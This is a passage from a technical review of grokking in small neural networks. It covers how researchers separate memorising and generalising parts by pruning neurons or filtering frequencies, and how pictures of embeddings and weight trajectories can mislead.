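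No statistic in the table clearly passes both of the first two questions. Mehendale and Chopra's closest candidate is the size of the loss gradient, which is not a property of the weights alone. With a baseline of 5,000 steps, it gave early warning in all 15 small networks, by a median of 2,500 steps, and gave no false alarms in the five controls. With a baseline of 2,500 steps, it also gave a false alarm in every control, and with 10,000 steps it gave early warning in only three networks. The 5,000-step result was the only success among 63 combinations of statistic, baseline and threshold, and Mehendale and Chopra treat it as exploratory.

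## Separating the memorising and the general part of one network

Most weight statistics describe a whole matrix or an average over its neurons. If a network contains both a memorising and a general solution, such a statistic mixes the two, and part of the progress during the plateau would be a change in how much each contributes. The rise in excluded loss long before test loss drops suggests that the two solutions coexist, as do the networks of Power and colleagues that stored wrong answers and still generalised. Other researchers have tried to separate the two solutions by taking networks apart, usually neuron by neuron.

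### A few neurons take over

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied networks that grok sparse parity. Each input was a string of 40 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the answer was the product of the numbers at three fixed positions. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero. They trained it on 1,000 examples with a weight decay of 0.01.

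At each checkpoint, they extracted what they call the active subnetwork:

1. Rank the neurons by the size of their incoming weights.
2. Remove neurons from the bottom of the ranking, without any further training.
3. Keep the smallest number of neurons that still gives the same prediction as the full network on every input in a chosen set.

The size of this subnetwork fell by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped from chance to 100%. In five runs with different seeds, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Computing the size requires only the training inputs, but the size falls at the same time as the test loss, so it can't be used to predict that fall in advance.

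Merrill and colleagues then traced the neurons of the final subnetwork back through training, comparing their average norm with that of all the other neurons and that of a random set of the same size. The three averages were similar until slightly before the jump, when the norm of the final subnetwork began to grow rapidly. Most other neurons slowly shrank towards zero. The neurons that dominated when the network first fitted its data grew a little before the jump and then died out. These opposite changes cannot be seen in the norm of the whole network, which combines them.

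Merrill and colleagues also measured how often the final subnetwork and the remaining neurons, each on their own, gave the same test predictions as the full network. The final subnetwork came to match the full network at the jump, and the remaining neurons matched it less often afterwards. They describe this as a competition in which a sparse subnetwork takes over from a dense one. They believe the growth in norm causes the takeover, but they did not test this by changing the norms.

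Some of that growth follows from the selection, because the subnetwork consists of neurons chosen for being large at the end. But the selection doesn't explain why the growth came so late and so fast. On modular addition, the waves of the general solution strengthen over thousands of epochs, whereas here the future subnetwork looks like any other set of neurons for most of the plateau. The norm may miss some earlier progress, since a neuron can turn towards the three relevant positions without growing.

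The sparse subnetwork's size, 6 or 8 neurons, suggests what it computes. Three inputs of +1 or −1 form eight patterns, and a network can use one neuron for each. The neuron for the pattern (+1, −1, +1) computes $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 2$, which is 1 for that pattern and negative for every other. The output layer adds the neurons whose pattern has a product of +1 and subtracts the rest. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six neurons, and they suspect their networks use variants of these two constructions. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the networks learned it, so the extracted size shows only how compact the learned solution is.

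Neurons also become inactive on other tasks. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), which uses data from a physical model of magnets, reports that many did so, and many weights approached zero, while the network grokked between epochs 10,000 and 17,000.

### Wrong answers as markers

On ordinary data, a correct training answer does not show whether the network memorised it or computed it. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, distinguished the two by replacing some of the training answers with random ones. A network that has memorised a corrupted pair gives the wrong answer it was trained on, while a network that computes the rule gives the true one.

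The main network adds modulo 97 and has one hidden layer of 500 neurons that square their input. It trained on half of the 9,409 input pairs with a squared-error loss, and 35% of the training answers, about 1,650, were random. The outcome depended on weight decay.

| Weight decay | Wrong answers in the training data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all learned | Near 100% | Near 100% |
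| 5 | Some learned | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% |
| 15 | None learned | About 65% | 100% |

Training accuracy here counts the random answers as correct, so a network that ignores them scores about 65%. With a weight decay of 15, the network gave the true answers to the corrupted pairs, although its training data gave wrong ones. Without weight decay, it learned both the rule and the random answers, which Doshi and colleagues call coexistence.

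In runs with regularisation, the network first reached high accuracy on both the training and test pairs. Later it lost the wrong answers it had memorised, and training accuracy dropped suddenly from 100% to about 65%. With correctly labelled data, this second change would not affect accuracy, because the network could still compute the answers it no longer stored. Gaining the general solution and losing the memorised one are therefore separate events. In the account of Nanda and colleagues, test loss drops only as the network sheds its memorised answers, but here test accuracy was already high before then. The general solution only has to outweigh the interference from the memorised answers, and on this task it did so while they were still present.

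Corrupting answers also changes the training process it is meant to measure. A memorising part stays useful for fitting the corrupted answers, whereas in ordinary grokking it becomes redundant. The network may also learn corrupted answers at a different speed than correct ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that their networks learned wrong answers slightly earlier than correct ones when every step used all the training data. On images of handwritten digits with 5% wrong labels, accuracy after one epoch was 10.9% on the wrong labels and 2.9% on the correct ones. One epoch later the order had reversed, with 6.5% on the wrong labels and 46.3% on the correct ones.

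### The pruning test

Doshi and colleagues suspected that different neurons hold the rule and the exceptions. Since the general solution to modular addition consists of waves, they sorted the neurons by IPR, which is high for a periodic neuron. In the network trained without weight decay, the IPRs formed two distinct groups. They tested what each group does as follows:

1. Train a network on data with a known set of corrupted pairs.
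2. Compute the IPR of each neuron's weights and rank the neurons by it.
3. Remove the neuron with the lowest IPR by setting its outgoing weights to zero. Do not retrain.
4. Measure accuracy separately on the clean training pairs, on the corrupted training pairs (counting the wrong answer used in training as correct) and on the test pairs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no neurons are left, and plot the three accuracies against the fraction removed.
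6. Return to the intact network and do the same from the highest IPR downwards.

The table shows what happened in the network with coexistence, before removal went so far that everything failed.

| Neurons removed | Clean training pairs | Corrupted training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Lowest IPR first | Stays high | Falls steadily | Stays high |
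| Highest IPR first | Falls | Stays high | Falls |

Removing neurons with low IPR eliminated the memorised wrong answers but preserved the general rule, so overall training accuracy levelled off at about 65%, the share of training answers that were uncorrupted. Removing neurons with high IPR eliminated the rule instead, and the network still gave the wrong answers it had memorised. Accuracy fell sooner on the clean training pairs than on the corrupted ones, which suggests that the network had memorised the clean answers less firmly because the rule already supplied them.

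Mehendale and Chopra also found periodic neurons in networks trained on shuffled answers, so a high IPR does not establish that a neuron serves the general solution. Removing the neuron and measuring the damage is stronger evidence because it does test this, at least for the finished network. It would also help to remove neurons in random order, to show how much damage is done by losing any group of the same size.

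The test can also reveal memorised answers that do not affect the network's accuracy. Suppose that, on a corrupted pair, the periodic neurons raise the logit of the true answer by 5, while the others raise the logit of the stored wrong answer by 4. The network gives the true answer and appears to have ignored the corrupted example, but it would give the stored answer without the periodic neurons. Doshi and colleagues found this effect at a weight decay of 5, where removing the periodic (high-IPR) neurons made the network give the stored answers to more of the corrupted pairs. At a weight decay of 15, the increase was small and came only near the end, because few low-IPR neurons were left.

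The intact networks' outputs show the same balance. On corrupted pairs, the true answer and the stored answer both have high logits. The stored answer's logit is higher without weight decay, the two are about equal at a weight decay of 5, and the true answer's is much higher at 15. These are separate networks, not checkpoints of one run, but they show that the two solutions' shares can vary by degrees. A network still moves through weight space as its shares change, so the two descriptions are compatible. The pruning test also shows how this movement affects each solution.

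The balance can change even while both groups of neurons remain. Doshi and colleagues trained a network with batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's output and multiplies it by a learned factor. The distribution of IPRs was much the same as without batch normalisation, but the factors were larger for the periodic neurons. Training had reduced the memorising neurons' output without removing them, so counting periodic neurons would not have revealed the change.

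### Finding a part or creating one

A subnetwork that generalises after pruning may not have worked as a unit inside the full network. Five hundred neurons have about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ subsets, and a search through enough of them could find one that gives good answers by luck. This is unlikely in the pruning test, which uses at most 500 subsets in each direction, in an order that depends only on the weights. Liu and Lu choose the best cut-off in their ranking using a separate fifth of the pairs, and measure test accuracy on other pairs.

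A subnetwork that works at the end of training may also have done little earlier. In *MINAR* (2026), a network trained on the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, generalised almost immediately, but the weights that ended up in its pruned circuit generalised later. Regularisation had condensed a general solution into fewer weights, so tracking only the final circuit would have put the start of generalisation too late. This explanation fits the networks of Merrill and colleagues less well, because their test accuracy was at chance before the sparse subnetwork grew, so they had no working general solution to condense.

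The size of the extracted part also depends on how one trains and prunes the network. Sager and colleagues found the same wave-based algorithm spread over the equivalent of about 154 or 254 of 256 neurons, depending on the learning rule, with similar test accuracy, so a general solution need not be sparse. Doshi and colleagues varied the network's width from 500 to 10,000 neurons, with 40 seeds, and found that the number of neurons needed to keep generalisation grew more slowly than the width. A growing margin can also make the extracted part look smaller, as it did when Mehendale and Chopra counted singular directions.

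### Neurons or waves

Liu and Lu repeated the separation under harsher conditions and dispute that neurons are the right unit for it. They trained networks with up to 4,097 ReLU neurons on half of the pairs modulo 113, with up to 80% of the answers wrong. They ranked neurons by IPR or by a score they call strength, the largest contribution a neuron's weights allow it to make to any logit. Strength doesn't require the weights to form waves, so it also works on modular multiplication, where the IPR computed in the ordinary order of the numbers helps little.

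Wide enough networks were found to contain two non-overlapping groups of neurons, one that generalised best and one that was enough to reproduce the wrong answers. This agrees with Doshi and colleagues. But keeping only the first group improved test accuracy by a limited amount, mostly when there were few wrong answers.

Splitting each neuron worked much better:

1. Find the strongest frequency in the neuron's outgoing weights.
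2. Keep only this frequency in its outgoing weights and in both sets of incoming weights.
3. Build one network from the kept waves of all the neurons, and a second network from everything left over.

The network of kept waves reached nearly perfect test accuracy even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. Only about 1,280 training pairs, a tenth of the whole table, then had a correct answer. The leftover network kept most of the ability to reproduce wrong answers and contributed little to accuracy on the test pairs. The original network had learned the rule, but its memorised answers had masked the rule's effect on its output.

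Filtering one group of neurons and discarding the rest worked considerably worse than filtering the whole network, so the discarded neurons must have contained useful waves. Liu and Lu conclude that the general solution is spread across the network and mixed with the memorised answers inside individual neurons.

One could object that the filter creates the rule, since it turns every neuron into a wave whether or not the neuron had learned one. The phases, which fix where each wave starts, count against this. Suppose a neuron squares the sum of two waves with phases $\varphi_a$ and $\varphi_b$, and its outgoing weights form a wave with phase $\varphi_c$. Its contribution to the logit of answer $c$ then includes the term

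$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c) + \varphi_a + \varphi_b - \varphi_c\big).$$

If $\varphi_a + \varphi_b = \varphi_c$, the phases drop out and the term is largest at the correct answer. Terms from neurons that meet this condition reinforce one another, whereas they would mostly cancel if the phases were unrelated. Liu and Lu found that the waves the filter kept in their trained networks approximately satisfied the condition, with larger errors when there were more wrong answers. The filter doesn't change the phases, so the agreement must come from training. Filtering an untrained network would be a simple control.

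Each way of splitting a network has a drawback. With one hidden layer, the logits are the sum of the neurons' contributions and a constant, so if the neurons are divided into two groups, the groups' contributions and the constant add up exactly to the full output. The contributions of waves do not add up this way. For example, if a ReLU neuron receives 2 from its main wave and −3 from everything else, it outputs 0, but the two parts alone would output 2 and 0. Filtering also requires knowing that the solution consists of waves.

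Keeping only the strongest frequencies separates the two solutions less completely in a transformer. When Liu and Lu kept the 20 strongest frequencies in the weights that produce the logits, test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, and accuracy on the clean training pairs fell from 100% to 98.1%. Accuracy on the corrupted pairs fell from 100% to 36.8%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so the strongest frequencies also held some of the memorised answers.

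Another experiment separated the two solutions without removing a neuron or a frequency. Liu and Lu took trained ReLU networks and replaced the function $\max(x,0)$ in every neuron with its mirror image, $\max(-x,0)$. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved, and accuracy on the corrupted pairs fell. The two functions can be written as

$$\max(x,0) = \frac{|x|+x}{2}, \qquad \max(-x,0) = \frac{|x|-x}{2},$$

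so the swap reverses only the $x$ term. The rule survives this change, but the memorised answers depend on the exact combination of both terms.

### Neurons that serve both solutions

Even in the networks where pruning works well, the label "memorising neuron" is only partly accurate. A neuron that squares its input produces unwanted terms besides the one above. These cancel almost completely in a very wide network with evenly spread phases, but less well with 500 neurons. Doshi and colleagues found that, without weight decay, low-IPR neurons help to cancel the remainder. These neurons therefore store wrong answers and also reduce the error in the general solution's output.

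This second role affects the loss but has little effect on accuracy. Removing low-IPR neurons lowers the test loss by reducing interference and raises it by weakening the cancellation. In the network with coexistence, the test loss neither rose nor fell steadily. At a weight decay of 5, it fell at first, as expected if the removed neurons had only memorised. Repeats of the pruning test should therefore record losses as well as accuracies.

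The part of a network that dominates before grokking may also do more than memorise. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers on addition and on division, and tracked test accuracy before it jumped. On division it was near zero. On addition it matched the share of test answers that could be found by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result in the training set, since 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 have the same answer. With half of the pairs in the training set, this would cover about half of the test pairs. The addition networks had learned that order doesn't matter before they learned to add, so dividing them into a memorising and a general part leaves out an intermediate solution.

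### Rules and exceptions in one set of weights

Memorisation and generalisation can coexist without separate parts. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simpler learner mathematically. Each input is a list of random numbers. A fixed rule determines most of the labels, and the remaining fraction $\varepsilon$ are random "facts". The training data does not mark which labels are facts, but the learner has to recall them and apply the rule to new inputs.

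The learners in their theory fit a single set of adjustable weights on top of fixed features, so no group of neurons specialises during training. With enough spare capacity, the same weights can both capture the rule and store the facts. Regularisation can improve performance on the rule while worsening it on the facts, much as weight decay did in the networks of Doshi and colleagues. How far the two goals conflict depends on the features. In experiments with photographs, the conflict persisted with fixed features but was much smaller in deeper networks that learned their own features. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) applies a similar learner to ordering tasks, where most comparisons follow from a ranking and a few contradict it.

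Spare capacity matters in the arithmetic networks too. Liu and Lu found that once a ReLU network was wide enough to store all the wrong answers, extra width improved test accuracy or left it unchanged. But a network that uses the same incoming weights for both numbers must give the same answer to 3 + 4 and 4 + 3, so it cannot store a wrong answer for only one of them, however wide it is. When Liu and Lu gave both orders the same wrong answer, wide networks of this kind memorised the wrong answers and also generalised.

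## Pictures of weight matrices and embeddings

Ranking neurons by how periodic they are makes sense only if one already suspects that the general solution consists of waves. That suspicion often comes from pictures of the weights. A heatmap shows every weight in a matrix as a coloured cell. A projection shows each input number's embedding, the long list of values that represents it inside the network, as a point on the page. A Fourier plot shows how much of each frequency a matrix contains.

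### From noise to waves in a 24-neuron network

In the interactive article by Pearce and colleagues, readers can move through a training run and watch the weights of the 24-neuron network that adds modulo 67. Heatmaps show its input and output weights, with a row for each neuron and a column for each number from 0 to 66. Early in training, the heatmaps look like noise. Bands appear as test accuracy rises, and by the end each neuron's weights rise and fall several times across its row.

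The bands are hard to compare because the neurons are in no particular order and have different frequencies. Pearce and colleagues therefore redraw the matrices:

1. Rewrite each neuron's 67 weights as a sum of waves, which gives an amount of cosine and an amount of sine for each frequency from 1 to 33.
2. Group the neurons by their strongest frequency at the end of training. In the main example, the groups have frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26.
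3. Draw each neuron in a group as a point, with its amount of cosine on one axis and its amount of sine on the other. Do this separately for the input and output weights.

To interpret these plots, they trained a five-neuron network in which the numbers already lay on a circle. It reached perfect accuracy with only 20 trained weights. Its neurons were spread almost evenly around a circle in the input plot, and their angles were doubled, modulo 360 degrees, in the output plot. For example, input angles of 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees become output angles of 0, 144, 288, 72 and 216 degrees. Joining the output points in the order of the input angles draws a five-pointed star. The same kind of star appears in the 24-neuron network.

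The doubled angle meets the condition on phases that Liu and Lu found in their networks: the output phase is the sum of the two input phases, so the neurons reinforce one another at the correct answer. Let $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ be the angles of $a$, $b$ and the candidate answer $c$. If the neurons squared their input, five evenly spaced ones would together give $c$ the logit

$$5\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\Big)\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma).$$

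The actual network uses ReLU neurons, so the formula holds only approximately.

In the run shown, test loss improves after a short plateau at step 45,000. The frequency-7 neurons begin to form a star at that point, and their combined output comes closer to a wave. Because the star forms at the same time as the improvement, it could not be used to predict the improvement in this run.

### Circles and parallelograms

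An embedding may have hundreds of values, so drawing it means discarding most of them. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The usual picture shows each point's position along the first two directions.

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper that shares some authors with *Omnigrok*, includes such pictures for a transformer that adds modulo 53. Its embeddings have 256 values each. The 53 points showed no visible pattern while the network fitted only its training data, but formed a circle when it generalised perfectly.

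To measure structure with a number, Liu and colleagues used a simpler network that does ordinary addition, without a modulus. It adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes only the sum to its later layers, which they call the decoder. Suppose the embeddings satisfy

$$E_5+E_9=E_6+E_8.$$

The decoder then receives the same input for 5 + 9 as for 6 + 8. If it has learned that 6 + 8 is 14, it must also output 14 for 5 + 9, even if that pair was not in the training data. The four embeddings form a parallelogram, which may be flattened onto a line.

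The representation quality index, or RQI, is the fraction of possible parallelograms that the embeddings actually form:

$$\text{RQI}=\frac{\text{parallelograms present}}{\text{parallelograms possible}}.$$

A parallelogram is possible if two pairs of numbers have the same sum, and it is present if the sums of their embeddings agree to within a small tolerance. The numbers 0 to 3 give three possible parallelograms, from 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. The table gives the index for four made-up sets of embeddings.

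| Embeddings of 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 | 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 | 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 | RQI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 3, 4 | 3 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 5 and 6 | 1/3 |
| 0, 3, 1, 7 | 1 and 6 | 7 and 4 | 10 and 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0), (1, 5), (2, 1), (3, 3) | (2, 1) and (2, 10) | (3, 3) and (3, 6) | (4, 8) and (4, 2) | 0 |

With the second set of embeddings, a network trained on 1 + 2 can also answer 0 + 3, but training on 1 + 1 doesn't help with 0 + 2.

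In networks that represent each of the numbers 0 to 9 with a single value, the accuracy that Liu and colleagues predicted from the parallelograms closely matched the measured accuracy. Their theory also predicts how much data a network needs. Each pair of training examples with the same answer pushes the embeddings towards one parallelogram. When the training set contains more than about 40% of all possible examples, it usually forces all the numbers into an evenly spaced line. The time networks took to reach an RQI of 0.95 changed sharply at about the same fraction.

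The index works less well with longer embeddings. In the last row of the table, the first coordinates are perfectly spaced, so a decoder that ignored the second coordinates could generalise, but the RQI is zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In the task using orderings of three objects, the predicted accuracy was only a lower bound, so those networks must also have generalised in some way that the index does not measure.

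The RQI is also unsuitable for circular embeddings. If an odd number of points are evenly spaced on a circle, no two different pairs have the same vector sum, so the RQI is zero, even though this arrangement appears when the modular network generalises.

### Stripes in a method without neurons

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found a similar change in a method that is not a neural network. A kernel machine makes predictions by comparing a new input with every training example. Their method, the Recursive Feature Machine, repeatedly changes how it compares them:

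1. Fit a kernel machine exactly to the training data.
2. Measure how its outputs respond to small changes in each entry of the input. If $J_i$ is the matrix of these responses at training example $i$, with a row for each input entry, compute the average of $J_iJ_i^\top$ over the $n$ examples, known as the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_iJ_i^\top.$$

3. Use the square root of $G$ as the feature matrix, which determines how much each combination of entries counts in the next comparison. Return to step 1.

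For arithmetic modulo 61, the input has 61 entries for $a$ and 61 for $b$, so the feature matrix is 122 × 122. Training loss was zero at every iteration because the fit was exact. Test loss and accuracy hardly changed for about eight iterations, then accuracy rose quickly to 100%. The loss on the correct output alone was also flat, so averaging over the 61 outputs had not hidden any progress.

Over the same iterations, the block of the feature matrix that links $a$ to $b$ developed diagonal stripes. Each entry in a striped block depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers, or only on their sum. The stripes wrap around at the edges, as modular arithmetic does.

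Mallinar and colleagues measured this change in two ways. Circulant deviation is the variation along the wrapped diagonals, relative to the size of the whole block $A$:

$$D(A)=\frac{1}{\|A\|_F^2}\sum_j\sum_{x\in d_j}(x-\bar d_j)^2.$$

Here $d_j$ is the $j$-th wrapped diagonal, $\bar d_j$ is its average and $\|A\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$. A perfectly striped block has a deviation of 0, while a 3 × 3 block with a single nonzero entry has a deviation of 2/3. The second measure, AGOP alignment, is the cosine similarity between the current $G$ and the $G$ at the end of training.

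Both measures improved gradually, almost linearly at first, while the test loss was still flat. In neural networks with one hidden layer, both improved over 5 to 10 epochs in which the test loss did not. For addition and subtraction, however, circulant deviation began to improve late.

Alignment necessarily reaches 1 at the end of every run, even when the network only memorises, so its rise means little without a negative control. Circulant deviation doesn't have this problem, but using it requires knowing in advance to look for stripes.

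The stripes also appear to help with generalisation. Mallinar and colleagues gave an ordinary kernel machine a feature matrix with random stripes, and it outperformed the machine that learned its own features. They also trained a neural network on 17.5% of the pairs after transforming its inputs with a random striped matrix. It reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks with ordinary inputs had not done so after 3,000.

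Since this method groks without gradient descent or neural network weights, Mallinar and colleagues argue that no general explanation of grokking can depend on weight norm or circuit efficiency. Either could still cause the delay in neural networks, because different systems can have similar accuracy curves for different reasons.

### When a pattern looks like noise

For multiplication, the same feature matrix showed no visible stripes until Mallinar and colleagues reordered its rows and columns by successive powers of 2, which turns multiplication into addition of exponents. The two multiplication tables modulo 5 show the effect of this reordering. The left table lists the numbers as 1, 2, 3, 4, and the right one lists them in order of powers of 2, as 1, 2, 4, 3.

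$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3&4\\2&4&1&3\\3&1&4&2\\4&3&2&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&2&4&3\\2&4&3&1\\4&3&1&2\\3&1&2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Both tables contain the same information, but only the right one has constant diagonals, running from lower left to upper right. Mallinar and colleagues point out that the correct order may be unknown for other tasks, so a network could have a regular structure that looks random in every picture anyone draws.

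Column order also matters for addition. In the heatmap of the 24-neuron network, a row with frequency 4 completes a cycle about every 17 columns and shows broad bands. A row with frequency 26 is just as regular, but it completes a cycle every 2.6 columns and looks far more like noise.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) removes this difference by reordering the inputs separately for each frequency. Modulo 5, the cosine wave with frequency 2 has the values 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31 and −0.81 for inputs 0 to 4. Reordering the inputs as 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, which is one smooth cycle. After reordering, neurons from different networks that had looked unrelated turn out to have nearly the same shape.

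### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can also have similar circles but use them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to give the two inputs equal weight. Both arranged their embeddings in circles.

Zhong and colleagues call addition by rotation the clock algorithm. It needs to multiply the sines and cosines of the two inputs, which attention can help with. A network with fixed attention can only average the inputs' two points on the circle before its neurons act, and the average usually lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have averages on one line through the centre. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, and the network only has to find which slice the average falls in, so Zhong and colleagues call this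 the pizza algorithm.

For frequency 1, the table shows the three unordered pairs of numbers that sum to 2 modulo 5. Their averages all lie on the line at 72 degrees.

| Pair | Average of the two points | Position along the line | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | (0.31, 0.95) | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 2 | (0.10, 0.29) | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 + 4 | (−0.25, −0.77) | −0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |

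The third average is on the opposite side of the centre, so the network has to treat the two sides alike. It can do this by taking absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The resulting score for answer $c$ is approximately

$$\Big|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The clock score is the second factor alone. The first factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other, because their average is then close to the centre, where the slices meet. A second frequency can help. For example, the pair 0 + 2 has a pizza score of 0.81 at frequency 2. The five-neuron network of Pearce and colleagues depends on $a-b$ in a similar way, but with the factor squared.

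Zhong and colleagues use two tests to tell the algorithms apart:

- Distance irrelevance compares how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$ with how much it varies over all pairs. It is low if the logit depends mainly on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention 0.85.
- Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to either embedding affects the logits in the same way. It should, if the network uses only the average. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one input depends on the value of the other. The scores were 99.37% with fixed attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention.

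"The Clock and the Pizza" cut the embeddings of the fixed-attention network down to one circle at a time and compared the resulting logits with the pizza and clock formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%. In further runs that varied the strength of attention continuously, the networks changed from pizza to clock as attention became stronger.

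Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are different algorithms. They downloaded the networks Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the neurons by frequency and applied PCA to each group's values before the ReLU step. If attention had already added the angles, the input pairs should form a thin circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as expected from adding two points, and two components explained more than 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

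This also challenges the finding of Nanda and colleagues that attention already computes some of the products. But a shared disc does not by itself explain why the two networks score so differently on distance irrelevance, which depends only on their outputs. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues describe both networks as using versions of one general procedure, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers and the network combines these sets. A picture of the embeddings alone cannot settle the question, because the embeddings form circles in both networks.

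### Structure without a matching function

A network may not use every pattern in its weights. Nanda and colleagues' Fourier plot of their embedding table, with one bar per frequency, shows six strong frequencies. The sixth looks as meaningful as the five key ones, but the later layers make little use of it.

Zhong and colleagues found six circles in the embeddings of their fixed-attention network. Three of them were enough for 99.7% accuracy, while the other three alone gave 16.7%. The researchers suggest that the weaker circles formed early in training to help with pairs that lie opposite each other on the main circles, then lost most of their role as weight decay pruned the network.

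A network can have periodic embeddings while it memorises. Pearce and colleagues show a small network, trained without weight decay, that began to generalise and then switched to memorising while its embeddings were periodic. Someone who saw only its embeddings would probably conclude that it had generalised.

Networks can also generalise without arranging their embeddings in a circle. Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings, by a strict criterion, in only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve.

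### Still frames of a gradual change

A figure with only a few snapshots can make the change look more sudden than it was. If one frame comes from the plateau and the next from after the onset, a circle that grew over thousands of steps seems to appear all at once.

PCA adds to this effect because it shows the directions with the most variance, whether or not they matter for the task. With 53 random points in 256 dimensions, the top direction has about ten times the average variance by chance alone. A faint circle can therefore grow steadily for some time before it has enough variance to appear in the first two components.

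Liu and colleagues found evidence of such hidden structure by projecting the embeddings from earlier checkpoints onto the first few principal components of the final embeddings. This gave better accuracy than projecting them onto the directions in which they varied most at the time. The useful directions were therefore present before they became the directions of greatest variation, although finding them required the finished network.

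When the researchers projected the untrained embeddings onto the final axes, much of the circular structure was already visible. They suggest that training partly selects a structure present from the start. But the final embeddings retain some of their random starting values, which influence the final axes. The untrained embeddings would therefore tend to resemble the final pattern along those axes even if they had no special structure. Adding an artificial circle to random embeddings and repeating the projection would show how much of the resemblance comes from this effect.

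## Plotting the path of the weights during training

A picture of the embeddings shows a small part of a network's weights at a few moments. To follow a whole run, one can treat each checkpoint as a point in weight space and draw the path through them. Even a small transformer has about 300,000 weights, so one has to reduce each checkpoint to one or two numbers to plot it. How the path looks depends heavily on the method of reduction.

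### Position along a line

The simplest plot needs two reference checkpoints: $w_M$, from the plateau, and $w_G$, from after the network has generalised. Any other checkpoint $w$ has a position $s$ along the line from $w_M$ to $w_G$, and a distance $d$ from that line:

$$s=\frac{(w-w_M)\cdot(w_G-w_M)}{\|w_G-w_M\|^2},\qquad d=\|w-w_M-s\,(w_G-w_M)\|.$$

The position $s$ is 0 at the memorising checkpoint and 1 at the general one. Suppose there are only two weights and the endpoints are (0, 0) and (4, 0). The point (2, 3) has position $s = 8/16 = 0.5$ and distance $d = 3$ from the line. A plot of $s$ alone would put it in the same place as (2, 0). A real network has hundreds of thousands of directions at right angles to the line, and movement in any of them changes $d$ but not $s$.

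A researcher picks both endpoints from the run itself after seeing how it ended, so the position goes from 0 to 1 whatever happened in between. It would do the same in a negative control, using an early and a late checkpoint of a network that only ever memorised. Only the shape of the curve between the endpoints can be informative, and one would need to compare it with the same curve for a control.

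The memorising endpoint is also ambiguous, because a network can keep drifting along the zero-loss set after it has fitted its data. In Musat's two-weight model, the weights drift from (0, 2) to (1, 1) while the training example stays fitted. The checkpoint (0.75, 1.25) is 0.75 of the way to (1, 1) if the memorising endpoint is (0, 2), but only 0.5 of the way if the endpoint is (0.5, 1.5).

The general endpoint has the same problem. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) distinguishes the step at which median test accuracy first reaches 90% from the later step at which the effective rank has nearly settled at its final level. In Mehendale and Chopra's small network, test accuracy was 100% at both step 20,000 and step 100,000, so either checkpoint could serve as the general solution. But the first weight matrix kept growing between those steps, which puts the two checkpoints at least 314 units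 apart on average.

Some of the movement along the line may have little to do with either solution, because weight decay removes any part of the random starting weights that the loss does not maintain. If $w_M$ comes from early in the plateau, it still contains some of these leftover starting weights and $w_G$ does not. The position then rises as they fade, even if the network learns nothing.

### Principal components of a run

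Principal component analysis (PCA) lets the data choose the line. In the pictures of embeddings, each input number was a point. Here each checkpoint is a point, and the procedure is as follows:

1. Write each checkpoint as one long list of weights and subtract the starting weights.
2. Subtract the average of all these lists from each of them. This step is called centring, and some studies leave it out.
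3. Find the principal components of these lists.
4. Plot each checkpoint's position along the first two components.

If the lists form the rows of a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, component $k$ holds this share of the variance:

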